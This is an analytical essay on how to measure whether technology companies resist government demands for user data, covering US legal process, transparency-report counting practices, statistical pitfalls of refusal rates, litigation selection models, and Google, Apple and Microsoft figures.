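# Measuring whether technology companies resist government demands

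## What governments demand and what record a refusal leaves

Governments want technology companies to hand over records and change their services. Police ask for the name behind an email account, intelligence agencies order companies to hand over the messages of people abroad, and ministries tell platforms to take down posts. Some governments want weaker encryption. In 2026 governments also pressed AI companies over who may use their models and when they may release them. A *demand* is any request or order from a government body that a company do something, whether or not the law requires the company to comply. *Resistance* is anything the company does to avoid or limit compliance, from sending a letter that points out a missing signature to filing a lawsuit or leaving the country.

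Most of what the public knows about resistance comes from transparency reports, which companies usually publish twice a year and which show how many demands they received and how they answered. Each company compiles its report from its own files and by its own counting rules, and the law keeps some demands out of it. Reported refusal rates therefore depend partly on how companies record and count demands.

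### The kinds of demand

The first six rows below follow US law, which governs most of the large companies that publish reports.

| Demand | Who issues it | Does a judge approve it first? | May the company speak about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for basic customer details | An agency, or a prosecutor for a grand jury or trial | Usually not | Yes, unless a court adds a gag order |
| Court order for records other than message contents | A court, at an agency's request | Yes | Yes, unless a court adds a gag order |
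| Search warrant for message contents | A court, at an agency's request | Yes, on probable cause | Yes, unless a court adds a gag order |
| Emergency request | Police or another agency | No | Usually, once the danger has passed |
| National security letter | The FBI | No | Usually not |
| FISA order or directive | A secret court, or the government under a programme that court approves | For an order, yes; for a directive, only the programme | Only in broad numerical ranges |
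| Content removal | Ministries, police, courts | Sometimes | Varies by country |
| Change to security or encryption | In Britain a minister; in the US a court | Yes in both | In Britain no; in the US usually yes |
| Deployment demand (who may use an AI model, for what, when) | Any agency, including one that is also a customer | Depends on the form it takes | Depends on the form it takes |

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 introduced the levels of legal process, from subpoena to warrant, that agencies need to obtain customer data. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, an agency can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection records, length of service and means of payment. For other records, it needs a court order and must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter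 to an ongoing criminal investigation. Google gives the To and From lines of emails as an example of such records. An agency needs a warrant to get messages and photos.

That last rule is stricter than the statute, which as written still lets police get messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook began requiring warrants for private content in late 2010 or early 2011, according to The Hill's *Google details how it handles government requests for private data*. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* now bases the policy on *U.S. v. Warshak*, which held that email users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of their emails.

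An emergency request comes with none of these documents. The agency asserts that someone faces death or serious injury, and the company decides whether to believe it. In its report for the second half of 2025, Apple describes any disclosure in such cases as voluntary, so a company that declines an emergency request does not violate an order.

The government does not have to tell customers that it has obtained their records, so any warning is most likely to come from the company. But the U.S. Code lets a judge issue a gag order, which forbids a provider to tell anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order for as long as the court thinks appropriate. The judge must find reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation or delay a trial.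 In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 1,823 gag orders, which accompanied 32% of the US demands it received.

The FBI can issue a national security letter, and forbid the company to disclose it, without a judge's approval. The letter demands limited customer records, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares it to an administrative subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, the company must keep the letter secret if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may cause one of several listed harms. The company can petition a federal court to modify or set aside the letter if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful", according to the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters each year from 2023 to 2025, according to the Office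 of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Some of these went to banks and credit bureaus.

A special court issues FISA orders in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Under Section 702, the Act's best-known power, the court approves the surveillance programme once a year rather than issuing a warrant for each target. The government then sends companies directives to disclose the communications of particular foreigners abroad. ODNI estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, and in mid-July Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to revive it. CBS News's *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reported disagreement over what a lapse changes in practice.

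Demands to remove content have less legal structure. TSPA, a professional association for people who handle such demands at internet companies, notes that they come from governments, judges, lawyers and private citizens. A company can delete the post everywhere or block it only in the country whose law it breaks. Thai law forbids criticism of the monarchy but most companies' rules allow it, so platforms often block such posts only in Thailand. If a post also violates the platform's own rules, the company may remove it worldwide and log a rule violation, so its count of government demands may never include this one.

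Security demands are rarer and harder to see. In Britain, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which may require it to maintain the ability to remove its own encryption. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it. In the best-known American case, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone, and Apple fought the order publicly. Microsoft publishes a statement that it gives no government its encryption keys or the ability to break its encryption, but it does not publish how many governments have asked.

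Deployment demands have no standard form. An agency might make one through a contract, a regulation or a phone call, and that choice determines whether a judge sees the demand and whether the company can talk about it publicly.

### Ways to resist

The easiest way for a company to resist a demand is to send it back. Microsoft says it may do so when a demand lacks a signature, has the wrong dates, should have gone to another company, exceeds the agency's authority or asks for too much. Most of these problems are clerical. Objecting to them takes a competent legal department more than courage, and the agency can usually fix them within days.

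A company goes further when it narrows a demand, accepting that the agency is entitled to something but arguing about how much. When police want a business customer's data, Microsoft also tries to redirect them to the business, which then has to decide whether to fight.

Notifying the user has a similar effect, since a person who learns of a demand can go to court even if the company will not. Google says it emails the account holder before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. That promise proved valuable when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began sending subpoenas to unmask its critics. Trujillo (2026), in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, compiled the known cases for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and thinks the list is probably incomplete, because such subpoenas typically surface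 only when a notified user sues or a company mentions them in a transparency report. One foreign student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest at Cornell accuses Google of breaking its notice policy over an ICE subpoena, and Google responded in a statement to Android Authority. In November 2026, civil-liberties lawyers asked a court to block grand jury subpoenas with the same aim, ABC News reported in *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

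A company can also ask a court to cancel or modify the demand itself. In 2006 the US government wanted two months of search queries from the major search engines. Google was the only one to refuse, according to its *Legal process* (2022), and a court eventually denied the government's request. Court challenges leave the best record of any form of resistance because court files usually become public. They are also slow and expensive, so companies challenge only a tiny share of demands this way.

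Other forms of resistance happen before any demand arrives. A company can decline to collect data, or encrypt it so that only the customer holds the key. Police sometimes send "geofence" requests, which ask a company to identify every device that was near a given place at a given time. Apple replies that it has no data to give. As a last resort, a company can leave the country. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 when it stopped censoring results for Beijing. A company that has left a country will receive fewer demands from it, so its later tables will show lower numbers.

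### How companies came to publish

Google published the first transparency report on government requests for user data in April 2010, citing its commitments to the Global Network Initiative, a body that sets free-expression and privacy principles for technology companies. *A Spotlight on Transparency*, published by New America, a think tank that Google helps to fund, dates the practice from that report. The early reports counted demands but did not show how Google responded. The company first added the share of requests for which it produced data with the figures for July to December 2010, according to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, and added the number of accounts half a year later.

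The practice stayed small until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents naming companies whose data the US government used for surveillance. Customers wanted to know how much their providers had handed over, but the providers could not legally tell them. Apple's report that November gave the number of US account requests only as a range, between 1,000 and 2,000, and omitted national security orders because the law required it (MacRumors, *Apple Publishes Report Outlining Government Information Requests*, 2013). Microsoft and other companies sued the government in 2014 and won an agreement that let them publish ranges. Congress wrote a version of that agreement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

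The number of technology companies worldwide publishing these reports grew from two in 2012 to 71 in 2020, according to figures from the advocacy group Access Now cited in *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022). Publishers now include internet platforms, device makers, cloud providers, phone and cable companies, and a few universities, beginning with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015. The quality of the reports varies a good deal. Of the phone and internet providers that Ballard and Parsons examined in Canada, Britain and the United States, only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica gave every detail they looked for: the types of demand, the number of demands, the share complied with and the customers affected. One Canadian provider, Shaw, reported the demands it received in bands of 0 to 100.

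### One request, from arrival to published row

Suppose a detective investigating an online fraud wants to know who runs an email account and what that person wrote over the past year. If she knows that the provider keeps no such data, or cannot decrypt it, she may never ask. The company's design has then prevented her from getting the information, but no table of government demands will show this because she never made one.

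An investigator who asks a provider for a user's data may begin with a preservation request, which requires the provider to keep a copy for 90 days, renewable once, while she prepares her legal demand. Google counts these requests separately and excludes them from its total. She then sends a subpoena for both the user's name and emails. If she withdraws it early, Google may leave it out of the total too. For the second half of 2020, it excluded demands that agencies withdrew because of Covid-19 before it had processed them.

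A reviewer at the company reads the subpoena. The company requires a warrant for emails, so the reviewer sends the name and the sign-in records and refuses the rest, including a year of someone's correspondence. Under Google's rules, a request that yields any data counts toward the percentage answered, even if the company objected to most of it, so that figure doesn't show the refusal.

Apple counts the account requests it "challenged in part or rejected in full". In the second half of 2025, this category included 3,043 of the 16,809 requests from the United States. Apple provided no data for only 1,533 requests, so in at least 1,510 cases it objected but still provided some data. The count does not distinguish a lawsuit from an email asking for a narrower date range.

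The table can also overstate resistance. If Apple rejects a subpoena outright over a wrong date, and the detective corrects it and sends it again, Apple counts the corrected version as a new request. The table then shows one rejection and one success, even though the detective got everything she was entitled to.

A demand can also fail because the company warns the user, who hires a lawyer, and the agency gives up. None of the seventeen tables in Apple's report covers notice to customers. A grand jury subpoena of 14 April 2026 sought the YouTube account information of two journalists, Georgia Fort and Don Lemon, and the government had dropped it by 27 May, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Reporters’ YouTube accounts subpoenaed; orders later dropped*. A half-yearly total would not show whether Google had any part in that. Private objections are just as hard to find in such totals.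 Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026) reports only a handful of known objections by large social media companies.

A company may also search for the requested data and find none. Google counts empty searches and complete refusals together, as requests that produced no data. Microsoft separates the two for consumer accounts, but for business customers it combines rejections, withdrawals, empty searches and successful redirections into one figure.

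Apple's and Microsoft's reports do not show how the companies responded to national security letters from the FBI. Apple reports how many of these letters and FISA orders it received, and how many accounts they named, in bands of 500, with no column for its responses. Microsoft says that receiving an order does not mean it disclosed anything, and that it has successfully challenged some orders in court, but its national security table has no column for outcomes either.

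## Why a refusal rate is not the same as resistance

Even if a company recorded every demand accurately, counted each one once and published every outcome, its refusal rate would depend on what governments send it as well as how it behaves. The rate can therefore fall when the company's behavior hasn't changed, or rise while the company is giving in.

### The rate as a weighted sum

Some demands are defective. The agency has used a subpoena where it needs a warrant, say, or has asked for more than the law allows. The rest are valid. Call the defective share *d*, the chance that the company refuses a defective demand *a*, and the chance that it refuses a valid one *b*. Then:

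refusal rate = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

Any careful legal department would refuse a defective demand, but a company that refuses a valid one takes a legal risk for its users. So *b* is closer to what people mean when they ask whether companies resist governments.

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 demands, 20% of them defective. It refuses 90% of the defective demands and 2% of the valid ones. Officials then learn to draft better demands, until only 5% are defective, while the company continues to refuse the same share of each kind.

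| | Defective demands | Of these, refused | Valid demands | Of these, refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor drafting | 200 | 180 | 800 | 16 | 19.6% |
| Better drafting | 50 | 45 | 950 | 19 | 6.4% |

In this example, the training course for police cuts the published rate by two-thirds, even though the company is just as willing to resist as before. If the drafting stays poor and the company instead stops resisting valid demands altogether, *b* falls from 2% to zero, but the rate falls only from 19.6% to 18%. That drop is about an eighth of the one the training course produces.

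Readers cannot work out how often a company refuses valid demands from the published figure either, because that figure also depends on the share of demands that are defective and how often the company refuses those. If only 10% of demands were defective and the company still refused 90% of them, it would reach the same 19.6% by refusing about 12% of valid demands, roughly six times the first company's rate.

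Microsoft rejected 2,105 government demands in 2013 for not meeting legal requirements and 4,379 in 2014, according to eWeek's *Law-Enforcement Requests for Microsoft Data Drop in 2014*. The company may have become firmer after Snowden's leaks began partway through 2013, but rejections would also have doubled if agencies had sent twice as many defective demands.

Resubmitted demands widen the gap between the refusal rate and how often governments go without data. Apple counts a corrected demand as a new one. If agencies in the poor-drafting example fix and resend all 180 defective demands that the company refused, the company will have received 1,180 demands and refused about 200, or 17%. But the agencies will have gone without data in only about 20 of their original 1,000 cases.

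### Governments learn what will be accepted

Officials choose which requests to send, and they learn from the responses. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, explains how this affects an approval rate. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that approves FISA orders received 33,900 applications and denied eleven. Critics took the 99.97% approval rate as proof that the judges would approve any application.

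Clarke replies that agencies have little reason to file applications they expect to lose. An application takes time and puts the agency's reputation at risk, and after 33,900 of them the government has a fair idea of how the judges will treat the next. The court's staff also tell the government what the duty judge is inclined to do before it submits a final version, so it can fix a weak application or drop it. The court's presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes after the court intervened. None of those changes counts as a denial. In March 2026, a former chief judge of the court similarly said that its judges often require agencies to modify their requests (MLex, 2026).

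Both accounts come from judges who had reason to defend their court. But high approval rates are not unique to secret courts. Clarke found that judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 ordinary wiretap applications that American police and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012. The FISA court's approval rate doesn't prove that it is negligent, but it doesn't rule that out either, because judges who signed anything would produce the same figure.

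The argument applies only partly to companies. It assumes that demands are costly and answers are predictable, but a subpoena costs an agency little, and a detective writing to Google for the first time doesn't have 33,900 earlier attempts to learn from. We would therefore expect companies to refuse far more often than the court does, and they do. We would also expect them to refuse novices more often than experienced agencies. A company's firmness can also lower its refusal rate, because agencies that know it will fight a certain kind of demand may stop sending it.

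Companies that receive demands from the same agencies may also have similar rates for reasons that have little to do with their own attitudes. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that in the first half of 2017 Facebook gave American law enforcement at least some data in response to 85% of requests, Google 81% and Twitter 77%. Perhaps these three rather different companies were almost equally willing to cooperate, but their rates may also be similar because many of the same people drafted the demands they received.

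### What the count misses or misplaces

When a company cooperates most fully, there may be no demand to count. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, AT&T gave the National Security Agency access to an enormous volume of internet traffic under a programme that had no clear legal basis until 2008. *Cooperation or Resistance?* also describes how Western Union gave American intelligence agencies copies of all international cables during the Second World War and for thirty years afterwards. Neither arrangement would have had an obvious place in a table of legal orders and refusals. Ballard and Parsons warn that published figures may also conceal a smaller form of cooperation, in which companies coach governments in how to get data. Such coaching would lower *d*, and the company would look more compliant because the demands had improved.

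Empty searches distort the rate in the other direction. If the company in the better-drafting example holds no data for 13% of the demands it receives and counts those as refusals, its rate rises from 6.4% to about 18.6%, even though it still answers 98% of the valid demands it can answer.

Microsoft's separate figures for consumer accounts show how much it matters whether a refusal rate includes demands for which the company found no data. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft rejected 20.6% of 27,412 demands and found no data for another 13%. Ten years earlier, it had rejected 13% and found no data for 18.5%, according to eWeek's *Microsoft: Government Requests for User Data Rose in Last Half of 2015*. The rejection rate rose by more than half, but the total share of demands that yielded nothing rose only from 31.5% to 33.6%. The comparison is loose because Microsoft replaced its combined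 report with separate criminal, emergency and civil sections in 2017, according to the dataset *Microsoft Law Enforcement Requests*.

Microsoft puts all unsuccessful demands for business customers' data into a single category, so readers can't separate the demands it refused from those that police withdrew or that sought data that didn't exist. This category held 118 of 166 demands (71%) in the first half of 2024 and, according to Microsoft's later summary, 96 of 190 (51%) in the second half of 2025. Microsoft may have become more willing to hand over business data, or police may have withdrawn fewer demands or asked more often for data that existed.

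A refusal rate misses resistance when a company hands over only part of what a government demands. Google counts any disclosure as an answer, which is the usual practice according to TSPA. A company that disclosed only half of the data demanded by every valid warrant would therefore have a *b* of zero.

Counting narrowed demands separately would help, but it would not isolate resistance. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* (Fang, 2024) draws on 47 interviews with company staff who process search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who write them. The investigators know the case but often don't know what data the company holds, and companies change their products so often that warrants describe the data in outdated or informal terms. Staff then have to guess what the warrant means and cut it down to a manageable size, often by limiting the dates, number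 of accounts or volume of data. They sometimes withhold evidence the warrant called for or hand over evidence it didn't. Staff may therefore shorten a date range to make a search workable, without trying to protect anyone.

Encryption can raise or lower a company's refusal rate. If a company can't read its users' messages and the police keep asking for them, it may log each demand as a search that found nothing, which raises its refusal rate. If the police stop asking, those demands no longer appear in the company's figures. If they ask for the messages along with the account holder's name, the company can send only the name and count the demand as answered. The refusal rate can differ across these three cases even though the encryption protects the messages equally in each.

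A refusal rate also ignores the size of each demand, giving an order that covers many accounts the same weight as a subpoena for one person's name. In the first half of 2025, Apple received between 500 and 999 FISA orders for content and provided data from at least 75,500 accounts, an average of more than 75 accounts per order. Suppose that 999 of a company's 1,000 demands name one account each and the last names 5,000. If the company refuses 196 of the small demands and complies with the rest, it has refused 19.6% of demands but protected 3.3% of the accounts.

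### Rozenshtein's surveillance intermediaries

The best-known theory of why companies resist comes from *Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018). The title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and data storage. Government surveillance depends on their cooperation. Rozenshtein argues that they have both financial and ideological reasons to resist. After Snowden's leaks, for instance, American companies lost foreign customers and needed to repair their reputations.

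Rozenshtein describes three techniques that companies use to resist surveillance. They insist on procedure and go to court, giving only what the law requires. They design products that make surveillance harder, which he calls technological unilateralism. They also mobilise legislators and the public against surveillance. Only insistence on procedure has much chance of showing up in a refusal rate. A lawsuit adds at most one refusal to a table of thousands, lobbying adds none, and product design has the unpredictable effects just described.

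He argues that companies can strengthen democratic control by bringing surveillance before Congress and the courts, but that they weaken it when they redesign a product so that the government can't use its lawful powers. He also warns that companies' views on surveillance are often idiosyncratic and that the market doesn't reliably align them with what voters want.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* objects to describing companies in general as either resisters or helpers. AT&T and Western Union don't fit the first description, and Yahoo and Twitter challenged national security demands before Snowden's leaks, which is evidence against the second. The chapter instead explains companies' conduct by their circumstances. Google publicly refused the government's subpoena for search queries in January 2006, days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that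 it wanted to repair its image. Google's own history records a court victory, but according to the chapter it was only partial, and the company had to turn over some of the records. Apple complied at least seventy times with court orders to help unlock phones, and began fighting them after strong encryption had become one of its selling points.

Avidan Cover, a law professor whom Fang cites, argued in 2014 that service providers can't act as a check on government because they have vested interests in cooperating with it. *Cooperation or Resistance?* mentions one such interest, the wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

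Fang's own objection matters most for measurement. In her interviews, staff who process warrants cared mainly about getting through them and only secondarily about helping or hindering the police. Her evidence covers only search warrants, and both groups she interviewed were reluctant to talk about a sensitive subject. Still, her finding fits what one would expect of an office that handles thousands of demands. Rozenshtein may be right about the public fights, which executives and senior lawyers choose, and Fang may be right about the routine demands, which make up almost all of what a refusal rate counts.

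### Why court cases are a poor sample

A company that sues has plainly decided to resist, but a dispute reaches a judge only if neither side gives way first. Court cases are therefore a selected sample of disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presents the classic model of this selection.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain how it works. Place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. On one side of a threshold the plaintiff wins, and on the other the defendant does. Both sides know where the threshold is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, with some error. They go to trial when

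*P*p − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*p and *P*d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is what a trial would cost the two of them together, *S* is what settling would cost, and *J* is the amount at stake.

Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the threshold, and so expects to win half the time. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, which gives the plaintiff a 16% chance, so they disagree by 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would see about a 2% chance and the defendant 0.1%. The same disagreement about the facts would then leave them only about two points apart. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost $20,000 more than settling, they go to trial only when the gap exceeds 20 points, so they would try the first case and settle the second.

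Priest and Klein predicted from this that as both sides get better at judging their cases, only the closest cases will reach trial, and plaintiffs will win about half of them whatever the legal standard. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the prediction follows from the model's assumptions. But nearly all studies of real courts find win rates other than 50%, though Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, found support for the prediction in about half a million observations from Taiwanese courts, where far fewer cases settle than in America.

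The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In one study that Klerman and Lee review, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judged whether a doctor had made an error. Claims with a real error went to trial 10% of the time and claims without one 23%. Thirteenth-century English judges, for a while, took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. So the stronger claims tended to settle in the malpractice files and to be fought out in the medieval ones. Nobody can correct a court record for selection without knowing which way it ran. (A study of New York contingent-fee cases found almost no selection, so even its existence isn't guaranteed.)

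Disputes between governments and technology companies can end before a court rules, either because the company hands over the data or because the agency withdraws the demand. Microsoft dropped a lawsuit over gag orders in 2017 after the Justice Department told prosecutors to use them more sparingly. A list of judgments would omit that dispute, even though the company got much of what it wanted. The government also has reason to abandon a weak case, because a ruling against it may bind it in thousands of later cases. In Priest and Klein's model, the side with more at stake wins more than half of the cases that reach judgment, although the evidence for that prediction is thin.

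Companies also choose which demands to fight. Microsoft refused a 2013 warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016, before Congress changed the law. As *Cooperation or Resistance?* points out, Microsoft kept users' data near where they lived and could easily tell which emails were abroad. Google and Facebook constantly moved data around the world and would have struggled to follow the rule Microsoft sought, so their absence from that case is weak evidence that they cared less about privacy.

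Priest and Klein thought that win rates reveal nothing about the law. Klerman and Lee reply that selection is only partial in practice, so a change in the win rate over time can still be informative. Gelbach (2016) calls their position "unduly optimistic". For technology companies, it is safer to use court records as case histories, which show what a particular company was prepared to fight over.

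### What a test of retaliation needs

*Cooperation or Resistance?* mentions a telecommunications company that claims to have lost government contracts because it refused to work with the National Security Agency after 2001. The only way to tell whether such punishment makes a company resist less is to compare its conduct before and after, and most such comparisons are incomplete.

The punishment needs a date, such as August 2024 for the arrest of Telegram's founder in France or, roughly, early 2020 for the slowing of Facebook's servers in Vietnam. A long campaign of threats has no single date, and a company that gives in at the first threat will already have changed its behavior before any fine or arrest. Half-yearly reports make the timing even less clear, because a punishment in March falls in the middle of a reporting period.

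Judging whether a punishment changed a company's refusal rate requires figures from several periods before and after it. The earlier figures show the usual rate and any existing trend, and the later ones show whether a change lasted. If the rate was already falling by two points every half-year, another two-point fall may just continue that trend. Governments are also likely to punish a company when its refusal rate is unusually high, and an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway. The company must have used the same counting rules throughout.

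Measuring the effect of punishing a company also requires a comparison. Suppose the punished company's refusal rate in the country falls from 20% to 8%, while a rival's falls from 20% to 15% over the same period because the police have learned to draft better demands. Subtracting the rival's five-point fall from the company's twelve-point fall leaves seven points that better drafting doesn't explain. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have moved together and that the punishment didn't affect the rival. If fear of similar punishment also made the rival refuse less, some of its fall is an effect of retaliation, and the seven points understate that effect.

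The same company's refusal rate in another country can also help show whether the punishment caused a fall. If the rate falls everywhere at once, the company may have changed its counting rules or its lawyers. But it may also have responded to the punishment by softening its policy worldwide, so a comparison country works best alongside a comparison company. Snowden's leaks have a clear date, but they provide neither comparison because they affected all the large American companies at once and in many countries.

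Finally, the test needs the number of demands received. Fewer refusals may only mean fewer demands, and when a company gets a handful a year, one refusal can change the rate sharply. The number also matters because a government that has successfully punished a company may send it more demands. The company in the earlier example refused 19.6% of 1,000 demands and answered 804. After the punishment, it stops refusing valid demands and refuses only 60% of defective ones. The government then sends 3,000 demands, 40% of them defective. The company refuses 720, which raises its refusal rate to 24%. But it also answers 2,280 demands, nearly three times as many as before, including 480 defective ones, up from 20.

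## Company statistics on user data, and the outside checks on them

Google, Meta and Apple receive many times more government demands for user data than they did a decade ago. Google and Apple now provide at least some data in response to a larger share of them, while Microsoft's compliance rate has barely changed. The higher rates don't necessarily show that Google and Apple have become more willing to comply, because Google's rate fell for six years before it rose, and Apple objects to about five times as large a share of American demands as it did in 2020.

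### Google's rate fell, then rose

The longest series comes from Google's *Global requests for user information*, which counts demands since late 2009 and leaves out US national security orders. Its first compliance rate was 76%, for the second half of 2010. The rate fell to 60% by the second half of 2016 and rose to 82% by the first half of 2024. Apple's worldwide figures cover far fewer demands.

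| Worldwide | Demands | Accounts | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Jan–Jun 2011 | 15,744 | 25,342 | 72% |
| Google, Jul–Dec 2012 | 21,389 | 33,634 | 66% |
| Google, Jul–Dec 2016 | 45,550 | 74,074 | 60% |
| Google, Jul–Dec 2020 | 113,591 | 261,198 | 76% |
| Google, Jan–Jun 2024 | 236,520 | 510,794 | 82% |
| Apple, Jul–Dec 2020 | 10,757 | 51,472 | 83% |
| Apple, Jul–Dec 2024 | 28,745 | 82,729 | 77% |
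| Apple, Jul–Dec 2025 | 32,240 | 95,241 | 84% |

The number of demands to Google grew in nearly every half-year, both while the rate was falling and while it was rising, so volume alone doesn't explain either change.

Part of the early fall in Google's disclosure rate came from a change in which countries were making demands. In the second half of 2012, American agencies sent about 8,500 demands and got data 88% of the time, against 66% worldwide, according to The Verge's *Google saw more government requests for data in 2012*. Google therefore provided data for only about half of the demands from other countries. By the second half of 2015, the United States accounted for 12,523 of 40,677 demands, as ARY News' *Government requests for Google data hits record high* reported, so its share had fallen from 40% to 31%. Even if Google had kept providing data for 88% of American demands and half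 of the others, that shift would have lowered the worldwide rate from 66% to about 63%, close to the actual rate of 64%.

The later rise to 82%, however, is very unlikely to come from a change in the mix of countries alone. If each group's success rate had stayed at its 2012 level, the United States would have had to send more than four-fifths of all demands to produce that figure. Google must therefore be providing data in response to a much larger share of foreign demands than it used to. Even if American agencies still sent 31% of all demands in early 2024 and got data every time, everyone else would have needed a success rate of at least 74%, up from about half in 2012.

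Worldwide totals aren't enough to tell why the rate rose. The biggest jump came in the first half of 2019, when it went from 67% to 73% and Google received almost 17,000 more demands than in the previous six months. Google added demands about Nest, its maker of thermostats and cameras, to the figures for that half-year, but Nest probably didn't attract nearly that many. In January 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary also became the legal provider of its services to most European users, which may have given European police an easier route to the data. Another possibility is that foreign police learned what Google accepts.

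The number of demands that Google rejected or found no data for also grew, from roughly 18,000 in the second half of 2016 to roughly 43,000 in the first half of 2024. It grew even though an agency's chance of getting data improved over those years.

### Apple objects more and discloses more

Unlike Google's reports, Apple's have a column for demands the company objected to in part or in full. The US figures go back to the first half of 2013, and Apple corrected the count for that period in January 2014. Fortune (2016) reported the US figures for the second half of 2015.

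| Apple, United States | Demands | Accounts | Apple objected | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2013 | 927 | 2,330 | 11% | 81% |
| Jul–Dec 2015 | 1,015 | 5,192 | 11% | 82% |
| Jul–Dec 2020 | 5,995 | 37,402 | 3% | 88% |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 15,780 | 45,582 | 18% | 82% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 16,809 | 52,948 | 18% | 91% |

Apple resisted slightly less in late 2025 than in late 2020 if judged by its compliance rate, but more if judged by its objections to American demands, which rose from 203 to 3,043. Both measures could have risen if Apple now narrows demands that it once answered in full. As explained earlier, at least 1,510 of the 3,043 objections in late 2025 ended with Apple handing over some data.

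The figures from a year earlier, the second half of 2024, are harder to interpret. Apple objected to 2,852 American demands, and 2,866 produced no data. Apple could have completely rejected nearly all the demands it objected to, or it could have narrowed all 2,852 and found no data for a different 2,866. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A year later, Apple objected to the same share of demands, 18%, but its compliance rate was nine percentage points higher.

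Apple's compliance rate also rose outside the United States. Between late 2024 and late 2025, it went from 66% to 79% in Germany, from 83% to 88% in Britain and from 58% to 63% in France, though it stayed at 78% in Brazil. A change inside Apple seems a likelier cause than police in four countries all drafting better requests in the same year. Apple might have changed its policy, searched more effectively or recorded its answers differently.

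A company's statistics can change because its staff record the same responses differently. Apple also counts demands from private parties in the United States, such as people suing each other. In the second half of 2020, Apple reported that it rejected or challenged 74% of these without giving data, and it listed another 10% under "no data provided". By the second half of 2025, it put only 1% in the first category and 95% in the second, though the definitions had hardly changed. Apple had not become more generous to private litigants, who got data 16% of the time in 2020 and 4% in 2025. Most likely its staff had begun to log the same kind of answer in a different category. These aren't government demands, but if Apple's staff could reclassify so many private demands without telling readers, some of the rise in objections to government demands may also come from a change in recording.

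Comparing demands of the same legal type avoids some of these problems. Apple gives American agencies the contents of an account, such as photos and emails, only if they have a search warrant. (A wiretap order also allows access to some content, but Apple received only one in late 2025.) In the second half of 2020, Apple received 2,793 warrants for account data and provided content in response to 2,486 demands, or 89 for every 100 warrants. Five years later, it received 8,804 warrants and provided content 7,845 times, again 89 per 100. Apple counts some warrants separately because they arrive combined with orders to collect addressing data in real time. Adding all of those orders to the warrant totals lowers both ratios by two or three points, but they stay within a point of each other.

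Apple received three times as many warrants and provided content for about the same share of them as before. Because a judge has approved every warrant, this is probably the best evidence in the American figures that Apple's treatment of valid demands has held steady. Apple may still have changed how much content it provides each time.

Warrants made up 52% of the American account demands Apple received in late 2025, and subpoenas 41%. In late 2012, 22% of the American demands Google received were warrants and 68% were subpoenas, The Verge reported. Subpoenas also made up 64% of Apple's American demands about devices, which often concern lost or stolen phones. A rate for "US demands" can therefore cover mostly requests for a name or mostly requests for someone's correspondence.

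Emergency requests, which Apple may legally decline, went the other way.

| Apple, emergency requests worldwide | Requests | Rejected or challenged, no data given | Apple provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2020 | 1,162 | 0.7% | 93% |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 2,814 | 14% | 76% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3,343 | 8% | 79% |

In the United States, Apple rejected three emergency requests in late 2020 and 115 in late 2025. It can reject a request that is unclear or does not show an emergency, so the increase could reflect weaker requests or more suspicious staff. In either case, Apple became no easier to persuade, and possibly harder, on the requests where the decision is most clearly its own. An overall compliance rate hides this because Apple received almost ten times as many account demands as emergency requests.

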